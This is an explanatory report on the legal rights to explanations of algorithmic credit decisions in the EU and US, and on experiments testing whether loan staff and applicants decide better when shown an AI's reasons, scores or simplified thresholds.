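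Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when they suffer a seriously adverse decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* describes it as a right to learn what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system has to provide the explanation, not the company that built it. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so a bank still has this duty when a loan officer makes the final decision.

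Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, a few days before many of them were due to take effect. The stated reason was that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The dates below come from Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision.

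| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Staff training in AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight, for credit, courts and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight, for medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The right to an explanation took effect on time because the amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains it. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk start only in December 2027, so it is unclear how much practical effect the right has before then. The rule requiring suppliers to give users instructions about the system also starts on that date. Until then, a bank could owe a customer an explanation but have no right under the AI Act to demand the information it needs to write one. Public bodies have even longer for some older systems. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026)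 lists a deadline of August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

The amendment also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. The European Union says the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened small ones.

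Training and awareness may do little on their own. Wrong advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even after their course. Article 14 requires systems to let people notice and override errors, but neither it nor the FDA's condition on independent review requires anyone to measure how often they do.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an application to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

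The official commentary on Regulation B describes one way to find the reasons for a low score. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 40 points for length of credit history, 30 for debts and 20 for time in a job. If a refused applicant got 15, 28 and 18, the largest gap is in credit history, and the lender should name it first. The lender doesn't have to explain why a short history counted against the applicant. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

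In guidance on AI issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't identify the real reasons for a refusal. The lender also can't just pick the nearest reason from a standard form if it isn't the true one. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the regulation that the guidance interprets, so it would remain if the bureau withdrew the guidance.

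Loomis, who faced years in prison, could see the 21 answers in his report but had no right to learn which of them had raised his score. An American who is refused a credit card is entitled to know which factors mattered most in that decision.

### A human reviewer and the appearance of fairness

Many of these rules are based on the assumption that involving a person protects the people affected, and it does reassure them. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision.

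People considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a human. Adding a human reviewer, even one who hardly examined the recommendation, removed this difference among white and conservative participants and reduced it among Black liberals.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A court that added a rushed reviewer to a bad risk score could gain nearly as much public trust as it would from a careful review, at a fraction of the cost. Public complaints would then be unlikely to expose the problem. But the participants judged descriptions of cases, and someone whose own liberty was at stake might care more about how long the reviewer spent on the file.

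### Whether explanations help people challenge a wrong refusal

A right to an explanation is supposed to let people contest bad decisions. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator. They asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they had applied for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each of five applications. Participants earned money for correct answers. One decision was a correct approval, one was a correct refusal and three were wrong refusals.

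In one of the wrong refusals, the algorithm had used a false record of a debt collection that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In another, it had relied entirely on a past debt collection and left out an income of £180,000. In the last, it had left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Every participant saw the applicant's profile and one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants, but did not show how the algorithm used them. The second showed only the factors the algorithm considered, how important they were and whether they counted for or against the applicant. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows how many participants challenged each wrong refusal and how many felt confident that they could challenge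 a wrong decision.

| | List of data | Factors | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the refusal based on false data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Knowing the factors helped participants slightly with the false data, which they could spot by comparing two entries. It made them worse at noticing that the algorithm's logic was bad, and adding the rule made them worse still. Averaged over the three errors, participants made the correction about 73% of the time with the list of data and 61% with the rule. The wrong-override rate was about 5% in both groups, so the rule didn't just make people more reluctant to challenge the algorithm in general. Yet those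 who saw the rule were more confident than those who saw only the list, and more likely to think they had enough information.

Belton and colleagues suggest that people who can see the logic check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether it makes sense. Someone who sees a rule about debt collections may conclude that everything is in order when an applicant has one, while someone without the rule has to ask whether a person earning £180,000 is likely to miss a payment. This explanation fits the results well, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

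The right answers were the researchers' own predictions, based on a simplified model of credit records, not real repayments. The study included only one example of each kind of error, and the very high incomes may have made the bad logic unusually easy to see for anyone who ignored the explanation. The list of data might have had less of an advantage with applicants on ordinary incomes.

The experiment did not test the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested, which tells people how different data would have changed the result. The exact rule comes closest, because a reader can work out from it what would have led to approval. That helps someone who wants to correct a mistake in the data or apply again next year. But in this test, the exact rule was the least effective explanation for someone whose data were correct and who objected to the rule itself.

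## Lenders who let staff see the algorithm's reasons

The people in the FCA's experiment each looked at five imaginary applications. Loan staff look at hundreds of real ones, so they may be better at noticing when an algorithm's reasons don't fit the applicant. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) tested this in a field experiment where evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together.

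### When staff disagreed with the algorithm

The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicants, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not, which made four conditions. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of the research, the evaluators first decided each application on their own, then received the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision.

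In all four conditions, the final decisions were better than those of the evaluators alone or the algorithm alone. Some of the gain may come from the procedure, because evaluators who had already formed an opinion could compare it with the advice. Loan officers who see the application and the recommendation together might do less well.

Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it usually made sense. The improvement came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons did not disagree with it much more often, but they were right more often when they did.

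Suppose an algorithm correctly assesses 900 of 1,000 applications, and evaluators override it 80 times whether or not they see its reasons. Without the reasons, 44 of those overrides correct an error and 36 introduce one, for a net gain of eight correct decisions. With the reasons, 56 correct an error and 24 introduce one, for a net gain of 32. The override rate is the same in both cases, so a manager who tracked only that rate would miss the improvement.

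Wang and colleagues also found that the benefit did not keep rising as evaluators disagreed more with the algorithm, and Lu said that too much disagreement made decisions worse. This would be expected if evaluators override the most doubtful recommendations first. For example, if 35 of an evaluator's first 50 overrides were right, then 20 of the next 50 and 10 of the 50 after that, the evaluator would have made 20 more correct decisions than the algorithm after 50 overrides, 10 more after 100 and 20 fewer after 150.

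Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more often when their way of deciding differed from its own, but this difference did not improve the final decisions. A loan officer who gives job history more weight than the algorithm does will override it regularly, and may be wrong about how much job history matters.

### Reasons that contradict the recommendation

A cue that Wang and colleagues call algorithm self-contradiction did help. The evaluator notices that the factors the algorithm gives as its reasons do not fit together or do not fit its recommendation.

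Take a hypothetical shop assistant who applies for a small loan. The evaluator leans towards approval, but the algorithm recommends refusal and lists the three factors that influenced its score most:

- she repaid four earlier loans on time
- her income is six times the monthly instalment
- she changed her phone number last month

The first two are reasons to lend, so the refusal seems to rest on the phone number. The evaluator looks through the file, finds that the applicant moved to another city for her current job, and approves the loan. The algorithm also recommends refusing the next applicant, but its reasons are two missed payments, three other open loans and a low income. All three support refusal, so the evaluator doesn't overturn it.

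The evaluator in this example doesn't need to know how the algorithm works or how often it fails. The list of reasons shows which cases are worth checking again, much as the traffic light did for the physicians in Pakistan, and suggests what to check in each one.

A recommendation may be right even when it contradicts the listed reasons, because an algorithm may use dozens of factors and list only a few. Suppose it refuses anyone with more than 20 risk points. An applicant's repaid loans take off 15 points, their income takes off 10 and their phone number adds 15, so these listed factors come to −10. If 40 unlisted minor factors add one point each, the total is 30, and the algorithm refuses the applicant even though the listed factors favour them.

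The cue is also useless when the algorithm's reasons are wrong but consistent with its recommendation. For example, the second applicant's missed payments would still fit the refusal if they belonged to somebody else with the same name.

Lu said that the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who later defaulted. That is good for applicants and probably for the lender too, although even a small rise in defaults could offset much of the lender's gain.

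Disclosure was less reliable than the interview suggests. Lu's research summary reports that showing the rationale increased the value of the collaboration when evaluators had rich information but decreased it when they had limited information. A possible explanation for both results, which the summary doesn't test, is that an evaluator with little else in the file has nothing to check an odd reason against. In the example, the evaluator could defend the approval only because the file mentioned the move.

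### Seventy facts about a borrower

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) found a similar pattern in a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. According to W. P. Carey News' *Better together*, some staff saw 12 ordinary facts about each applicant, such as income, home ownership and payment history. Others saw about 60 more, including alcohol and tobacco purchases, phone use, spending on online games, and how often the applicant went to places such as malls and hospitals.

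| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Staff, before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Staff alone, with about 70 facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone, with about 70 facts | 5.2% |
| Staff with about 70 facts, the AI and its explanation | 3.1% |

Staff did not improve on the AI's performance when they had only the extra information or only the explanation. When they had both, the default rate fell well below the AI's own.

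Default rates can mislead, because a lender can lower its rate just by refusing more people. If 52 of 1,000 loans default, staff could cut the rate from 5.2% to 3.1% by refusing 200 of those borrowers, of whom 27 would have defaulted and 173 would have repaid. Lu and Zhang also report that predictions became more accurate, which makes it less likely that stricter lending explains the whole improvement.

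They attribute the result to "rethinking". When an explanation drew attention to an unfamiliar fact, staff connected it with overlooked facts that could correct the AI's mistake. Online gaming was one such unfamiliar fact. The AI relied heavily on it to judge creditworthiness, and because men play more than women, its decisions were biased by gender. Staff who saw the explanations reduced that bias.

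Lu explains this using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. A difficult file and an explanation together supposedly push people into slow thinking. A simpler reason may also be that nobody can weigh 70 facts at once, so staff use the explanation to choose which ones to read, whereas staff with 12 facts have probably read them all already.

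The explanations worked better for loan staff than the heat maps did for hospital clinicians, perhaps because a loan evaluator can look up a phone number or a gaming habit in the file. But Lu and Zhang worked on both lending experiments, so the agreement between the experiments is weaker evidence than a replication by another team would be. The explanations also help only if staff read them, and some decline to.

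### A lender that brought its loan officers back

Evaluators in these experiments worked mainly from a file, but a loan officer who can talk to the applicant may learn things that aren't in it. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues on how well people use such knowledge when they predict demand with an algorithm's help. People tended to give the algorithm's estimate the same weight every time, so they followed it too closely when they knew something important and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem.

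Lenders have a practical reason to ask whether the officer's extra knowledge is worth having, because algorithms can do very well without it. In a randomised experiment on car loans, algorithmic underwriting led to 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025, *Rise of the Machines*). The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans.

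Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender, based in Zhejiang Province, that has tried all three arrangements. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped the company's interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer make up for high risk by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company towards businesses that were harder to judge from data. The company hired experienced loan officers from other institutions and gave them the final decision.

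The AI now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal, a credit limit, an interest rate and a term. The company randomly assigns each application to an officer, who talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, then decides and writes down the reasons. Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

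| Average per approved loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, although it suggests terms even for applications it would refuse. The officers' decisions earned more on average, but their changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

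The extra profit came mostly from lending more. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company earned 5,933 yuan. To estimate the profit under the AI's terms, the researchers assumed that someone with half the limit would have borrowed half as much. That gives a profit of 3,491 yuan on 50,000 yuan, which is 2,442 yuan less than the company earned on the officer's terms. But the AI's terms would have earned about 7.0% of the amount lent, compared with 5.9% for the officer's. If the company could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to somebody else on similar terms, the AI's recommendation would have been more profitable.

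The estimate also assumes that borrowers would have repaid equally well under either set of terms. For applications the AI would have refused, it assumes that the company would have lent the AI's suggested amount to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate, again with the same repayment record. The estimate therefore doesn't credit the AI for avoiding borrowers who later defaulted. This probably matters less here than it would elsewhere, because the company almost always recovers at least the principal. Its methods can include contacting a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying. A loan recovered this way counts as a success in the profit figures, though the borrower might have been better off if the company had refused the loan.

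### The applications nobody can see

Chinese privacy law does not let the company keep data on applicants it rejects, so Chen and colleagues could study only approved loans. The 61% is a share of those loans, and it doesn't show how often officers overrode the AI's recommendations to refuse. For example, 610 overrides would be about 60% of those recommendations if officers followed another 400, but only about 13% if they followed another 4,000.

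The company told the researchers that officers rarely reject an application the AI has approved. If that is right, the officer and the AI agreed in nearly all the missing cases, and leaving them out does not affect the comparison between the two. But leaving them out hides any good borrowers whom both refused, and it prevents anyone from checking the company's account by counting the good borrowers whom officers refused against the AI's advice.

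### What officers added and what distorted their decisions

Differences between kinds of loans are easier to interpret than the average profit, because errors in the profit estimate are less likely to favour one kind over another. Chen and colleagues used the officers' notes to identify when officers had relied on soft information, meaning facts and impressions that are hard to put into a database. One officer wrote that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had grown because of a house renovation, which was now finished.

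| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution to profit, per 100 yuan lent |
|---|---|
| The notes mention family support | +0.46 |
| The notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| The notes discuss the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
| The officer decided during the busiest hours | −0.23 |
| The officer was behind on approvals that day | −0.70 |
| The officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.00 |
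| The borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

The average contribution was 0.21 yuan per 100 lent, so several of these differences are large enough to cancel it out. The company had deliberately added to the pressure to approve loans by putting up a large screen that showed everyone's progress in real time. Officers approved 41% of the loans while they were behind the usual pace. An explanation of the AI's recommendation would do little to help an officer who approves a doubtful loan to catch up with colleagues.

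Chen and colleagues attribute the figure for borrowers with other loans to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better. They argue that the AI's advantage is greatest in complicated cases and that officers should defer to it more in those cases. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". But the figure shows only that officers did worse with these borrowers, which could also happen if they trusted the AI and misjudged the borrowers' combined debts.

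The other sign of aversion is even less clear. Officers contributed less when they asked for documents the AI had already processed, such as bank statements. They may have asked because they distrusted the AI or because something about the application worried them. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the other circumstances.

In July 2024 the company began to evaluate officers on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their recent loans, weighted equally. Notes about family support and business prospects were then associated with larger gains than before, and shared origins no longer had a significant effect. But being behind on approvals did more damage, as did the circumstances the researchers associate with algorithm aversion. Officers who had more to lose from a bad loan may have trusted their own judgement more,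 even when the AI's was better. At about the same time, the company also separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds customers, so the new evaluation may not explain all of these changes.

Soft information could become less useful as applicants get help from AI. Lu's research summary describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, with different shares of applicants using a language model. When 15% to 30% used one, more qualified borrowers got loans and defaults did not rise. When 60% to 75% did, the applications sounded alike, and evaluators put in less effort and made worse decisions. Half-hour conversations are harder to hand over to a chatbot than written applications, which may be a reason for lenders to keep having them.

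### A banker's final say and the customer's trust

At a bank, the customer sometimes decides whether to follow a recommendation. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers built a model that gave investment advice and showed it to bankers, who had the final say over the advice. The bankers changed the kind of advice customers would get, but its average quality did not fall, so their corrections must have roughly made up for any errors they introduced.

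The researchers then invited customers visiting a branch to invest money that the experiment provided. Customers looked at the available loans, judged the risks and made a first decision. Each received one of three kinds of advice, assigned at random, and decided again. One group got the AI's advice, another got the bankers' version labelled as coming from a banker and an AI, and the third got the bankers' version labelled as a banker's own.

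Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, especially for riskier loans, and about as closely as advice that supposedly came from a banker alone. If they had believed that a banker working with an AI gives better advice than a banker alone, they should have followed the joint advice more closely than the banker's. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement worked mainly through emotional trust, and gave no evidence that people expected better advice.

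The bankers' advice differed from the AI's, so some customers may have followed the bankers' advice because of what it recommended rather than who gave it. A group that received the bankers' advice under the AI's name would have helped to separate the two effects, but Yang and colleagues decided that hiding the bankers' role from customers could be unethical.

In this case, customers earned more money by following the advice more closely, because the advice was good. Yang and colleagues point out that giving a person the final say reduces customers' aversion to AI advice "for better or worse". If the bank's model were poor, the banker's sign-off would be a form of human-washing, and customers would lose money by trusting it.

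## Loan decisions with avoided explanations and simplified scores

In the field experiment that Lu described to ASU News, the researchers decided which evaluators saw the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators who saw them were right more often when they disagreed with the algorithm. In an ordinary office, staff may have to open an explanation themselves, and they may prefer not to. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested when people choose to look at explanations.

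### Paying people to look away

*Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes how Chan recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers for a private US lender. Participants considered pairs of unemployed people who had each asked for $10,000 to cover living expenses. They saw facts such as income, family size, race and gender. An AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the safer loan, or override it and approve both.

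The loans were real. If Chan randomly drew a participant's response, that response determined what the lender did, and Chan planned to exclude anyone who hadn't understood this. Some participants got a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while the others got a dollar only if the loan was repaid.

In Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), most participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's prediction before deciding. The explanations included a vague description of how the AI worked, a version that added the financial reasons for the high-risk rating, and a version that also covered race and gender. The last two used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each fact contributed to a prediction.

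Suppose an AI predicts a 20% chance of default with no information about an applicant, 50% given only that she has a gap in her employment, 30% given only that she is a woman, and 90% given both. The gap adds 30 percentage points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 45. Being a woman adds 10 or 40 points, an average of 25. The two averages add up to the whole rise from 20% to 90%. Anyone who reads this explanation can see that the AI penalises women.

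About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to want the prediction and less likely to want the explanation. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, reports that avoidance of explanations increased by 8.8 percentage points, and by about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for unfairness.

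The people with money at stake seem to have been avoiding information about discrimination in particular, not just hurrying to earn their dollar. When Chan ran a version that replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even, the difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared. As long as people didn't know about the discrimination, they could follow the AI, collect the bonus and not feel that they had done anything wrong.

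Participants who learned from the explanation that race and gender had raised the predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to override the AI, a relative increase of 40.6%. These figures imply that the share who overrode it rose from about 18% to about 26%, so roughly three-quarters still followed the AI after seeing the explanation.

These overrides went against the profitable recommendation, and the result stayed the same when Chan accounted for how accurate participants thought the AI was. Participants apparently objected to how the AI had reached its prediction. If the prediction was sound, the accuracy formula would count most of these overrides as mistakes rather than corrections, even though US law forbids lenders to mark applicants down for their race or sex.

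The amounts of money were tiny, and the participants were not professionals. A loan officer may have far more to gain from a good repayment record, but also more to lose if a regulator finds discrimination, so the effect in a bank could be larger or smaller. The two borrowers' predicted risks were also as far apart as they could be. If the second borrower's risk were 30% instead of 90%, approving the loan would cost less, and people might be less afraid of finding a reason to approve it.

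Other participants could give up a little of their own money to reduce the earnings of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation while being paid for loan repayment. On average they took away 13.3% of that person's earnings, and the penalty was 51% higher if the person had chosen not to find out about the bias. A lender could therefore record who opens the explanation before deciding, although staff can open a page without reading it.

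An available explanation doesn't help a loan officer who has a reason not to look at it, and a repayment bonus can unintentionally create such a reason. The lender can remove the choice by showing the explanation on the screen by default. The legal duty to give refused applicants the main reasons doesn't ensure that the loan officer sees them, because the lender can work them out afterwards and send them in a letter that the officer never reads.

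### Misjudging what an explanation is worth

People may also skip an explanation because they don't see how it would help. Chan's second experiment removed the question of fairness and paid participants for correctly predicting whether a borrower had repaid. The AI had labelled the borrower "high risk", possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants named the most they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the cause. Under this method, known as BDM, participants buy the explanation at a random price if that price is no higher than their offer, so they do best by naming what it is worth to them.

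They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose that before the news, the borrower has an 80% chance of defaulting whether or not the gap caused the label. A participant should predict default either way, so the explanation is worth nothing. Now suppose the news lowers the chance of default to 20% if the gap caused the label, but leaves it at 80% if something else did. If the two causes are equally likely, the participant will be right half the time without the explanation and 80% of the time with it.

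The amount participants would pay fell by 25.6% after the news, perhaps because they felt they now knew enough about the borrower. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only among those whom Chan had guided through the logic of combining the two pieces of information.

A loan officer could easily make the same mistake. If she knows about an applicant's new contract, she may feel less need to ask whether a short job history lowered the score. The short tutorial worked well in the experiment, where participants immediately applied it to the case it covered. It is less clear that staff would remember it months later, when an applicant mentions something quite different.

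### Why a simpler score might help

While Chan's work suggests getting staff to look at more information, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tried showing them less. Their software shows the loan officer only whether the AI's score is above a threshold that everyone knows.

Suppose an AI gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying, and the lender gains as much from a good loan as it loses on a bad one. The loan officer has only the application form, and the AI has already taken everything on it into account. A perfect reasoner would approve the loan, because repayment is more likely than not. A hesitant officer reads the form, thinks the chance is 35%, averages that with the AI's estimate to get 47.5%, and refuses the loan. She mistakenly counts the form twice, much as the bail judges counted probation twice.

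Now suppose the screen shows only that the score is above 50. If applicants above 50 score 80 on average, the officer averages 35 and 80, gets 57.5%, and approves. She can no longer tell this applicant from those who scored 90, whom she would have approved anyway. The table adds two more applicants and assumes that scores below 50 average 20.

| Officer's own estimate | AI's score | Perfect reasoner | Officer who sees the score | Officer who sees "above 50" or "below 50" |
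|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 60% | Approves | 47.5%, refuses | 57.5%, approves |
| 65% | 40% | Refuses | 52.5%, approves | 42.5%, refuses |
| 15% | 95% | Approves | 55%, approves | 47.5%, refuses |

The simpler message hurts the last applicant, because only a very high score could have changed the officer's mind, and the officer no longer sees that score. Whether the simpler message helps overall depends on how common each kind of applicant is. It can't help someone who reasons perfectly, because they make no mistakes it could correct.

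The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a good loan earns G, a bad one loses L, and the chance of repayment is p, lending is worthwhile when pG > (1 − p)L, or

p > L / (G + L)

This gives 50% when G and L are equal, and 80% when a bad loan loses four times what a good one earns. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that this threshold is close to the best one even if the designer doesn't know what each officer thinks of each applicant. Their proof assumes that a small change in the threshold would not greatly change who follows the message, and that officers who follow it have seen much the same sort of evidence as those who don't.

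### The test with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited about 150 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years in the field, of whom 149 finished. After ten practice cases, each specialist decided 50 real past applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender, and earned a bonus of ten cents for each correct decision. They saw the loan amount, the yearly payment, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in the current job. Each specialist worked under all five conditions, with ten applications in each and the order randomised.

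| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's score, from 0 to 100 | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

With the threshold at 50, specialists did 4 points better than with the full score and 6 points better than without AI. They did not do significantly better with the full score than without AI. With thresholds of 30 and 70, they did about as well as without AI, so hiding information didn't help by itself.

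The 4-point gain is less certain than the 6-point one. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1 point to just over 7, and adjusting for differences between the applications shrinks the gain to 2.9 points. Among the 96 specialists who came through LinkedIn and Indeed, rather than sites for freelancers and survey-takers, the lead over no AI was still statistically significant, but the lead over the full score was not.

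The improvement came largely from the doubtful cases, as the theory predicts. When the AI's score was between 34 and 66, specialists were right 57.8% of the time with the full score, 66.3% with the threshold at 50, and 60.9% with no AI. Seeing a middling score such as 55 may therefore have made their decisions worse. The threshold message mainly stopped them from refusing people who would have repaid. It made no difference when a specialist already thought the applicant had at most a one-in-three chance of repaying.

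Decisions were also about 7% faster than with the full score. This saved only three seconds per application, with an average of 42.6 seconds, and the experiment was too small to measure speed well. When the specialists could choose their assistance for two final cases, 69 wanted the full score, 45 a threshold and 35 no AI.

### Different people, different thresholds

The threshold of 50 raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points over no AI and women's by 2.6. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that men were more willing to rely on the AI. However, they give conflicting figures for how accurate the two groups were without it. In one set, the men started about four points behind, so they may have had more room to improve. Less experienced specialists also seemed to gain more (7.2 points, compared with 3.7), but that difference could be due to chance.

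Participants estimated the chance that a bicycle was defective after a human inspector had called it defective, and again after an AI had. Both were right 75% of the time. The 36 specialists who gave the AI the most weight relative to the inspector did slightly better on the loans with the full score than with the threshold, but the difference was not significant. The other 113 did 4.4 points better with the threshold. This fits the example of the hesitant officer, because the message should mostly help people who give the AI too little weight.

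If people differ this much, each could have their own threshold. Dreyfuss and Hoong used the specialists' past decisions to predict which of the three thresholds would suit each one best. They predicted a threshold of 50 for 55% of the specialists, 70 for 30% and 30 for 15%, and that assigning thresholds this way would add another 2.5 points. The predicted gain comes from a statistical model fitted to ten decisions per person in each condition, so it needs to be tested on new decisions.

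Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered an experiment on personal thresholds. They planned to recruit 200 to 300 loan specialists, observe their decisions, and then give half of the specialists personal thresholds. The rest would get either the threshold of 50 or whichever display had worked best on average. Data collection was due to end in June 2025, but no results appear to have been published. A later abstract of *Calibrated Coarsening* repeats only the general claim that personal thresholds "can further improve outcomes".

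Even if personal thresholds work, a bank might hesitate to use them. An applicant with a score of 60 would get a "yes" from the software if one officer handled the file and a "no" if another did, and the bank would have to explain the difference to anyone who complained.

### Better decisions with less information

These results suggest that knowing more about a recommendation doesn't always help staff decide better. Accuracy was higher with the threshold than with the full score, even though only the full score let a specialist see whether a case was close. Similarly, written reasons failed to help in the MIT Solve experiment that Wright reported on.

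Telling the specialists what information the AI had didn't solve the problem either. The instructions said how accurate the AI was and that it had every detail on the specialists' form. A specialist who understood this should have followed the AI every time, and would have been right in about 82% of cases. The specialists kept overriding it, and even with the best threshold their accuracy was 8 percentage points lower. Perhaps they had skimmed the instructions, or 12 years of reading applications made it hard to believe that their own reading added nothing.

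But the experiment was set up so that it really did add nothing. Officers often have useful information that the AI lacks, as at the Chinese small-business lender that Chen and colleagues studied. Suppose an officer learns of a new contract that should raise an applicant's chance of repaying by ten points. She should approve the loan if the AI's score is 45 and refuse it if the score is 5, but she can't tell these cases apart if the screen shows only "below 50". Three bands instead of two would preserve some of this information, and the materials for the follow-up include such a version. Dreyfuss and Hoong are also running experiments in which people have information of their own, such as an interview.

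It is also unclear how far the result extends to other tasks. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky of people checking facts with an AI's help, in which simplifying the AI's score brought no benefit over showing it in full.

Accuracy is also only one reason to want staff to understand a recommendation. An officer who has seen only "below 50" can't explain a refusal or notice that the AI lowered the applicant's score because she is a woman. If the simpler message makes officers follow the AI more closely, they will also do so when it discriminates. The lender could leave checking for discrimination to an auditor whose pay doesn't depend on repayment. But roughly half of Chan's participants with a fixed bonus also skipped the explanation, so reading it would have to be part of the auditor's job.
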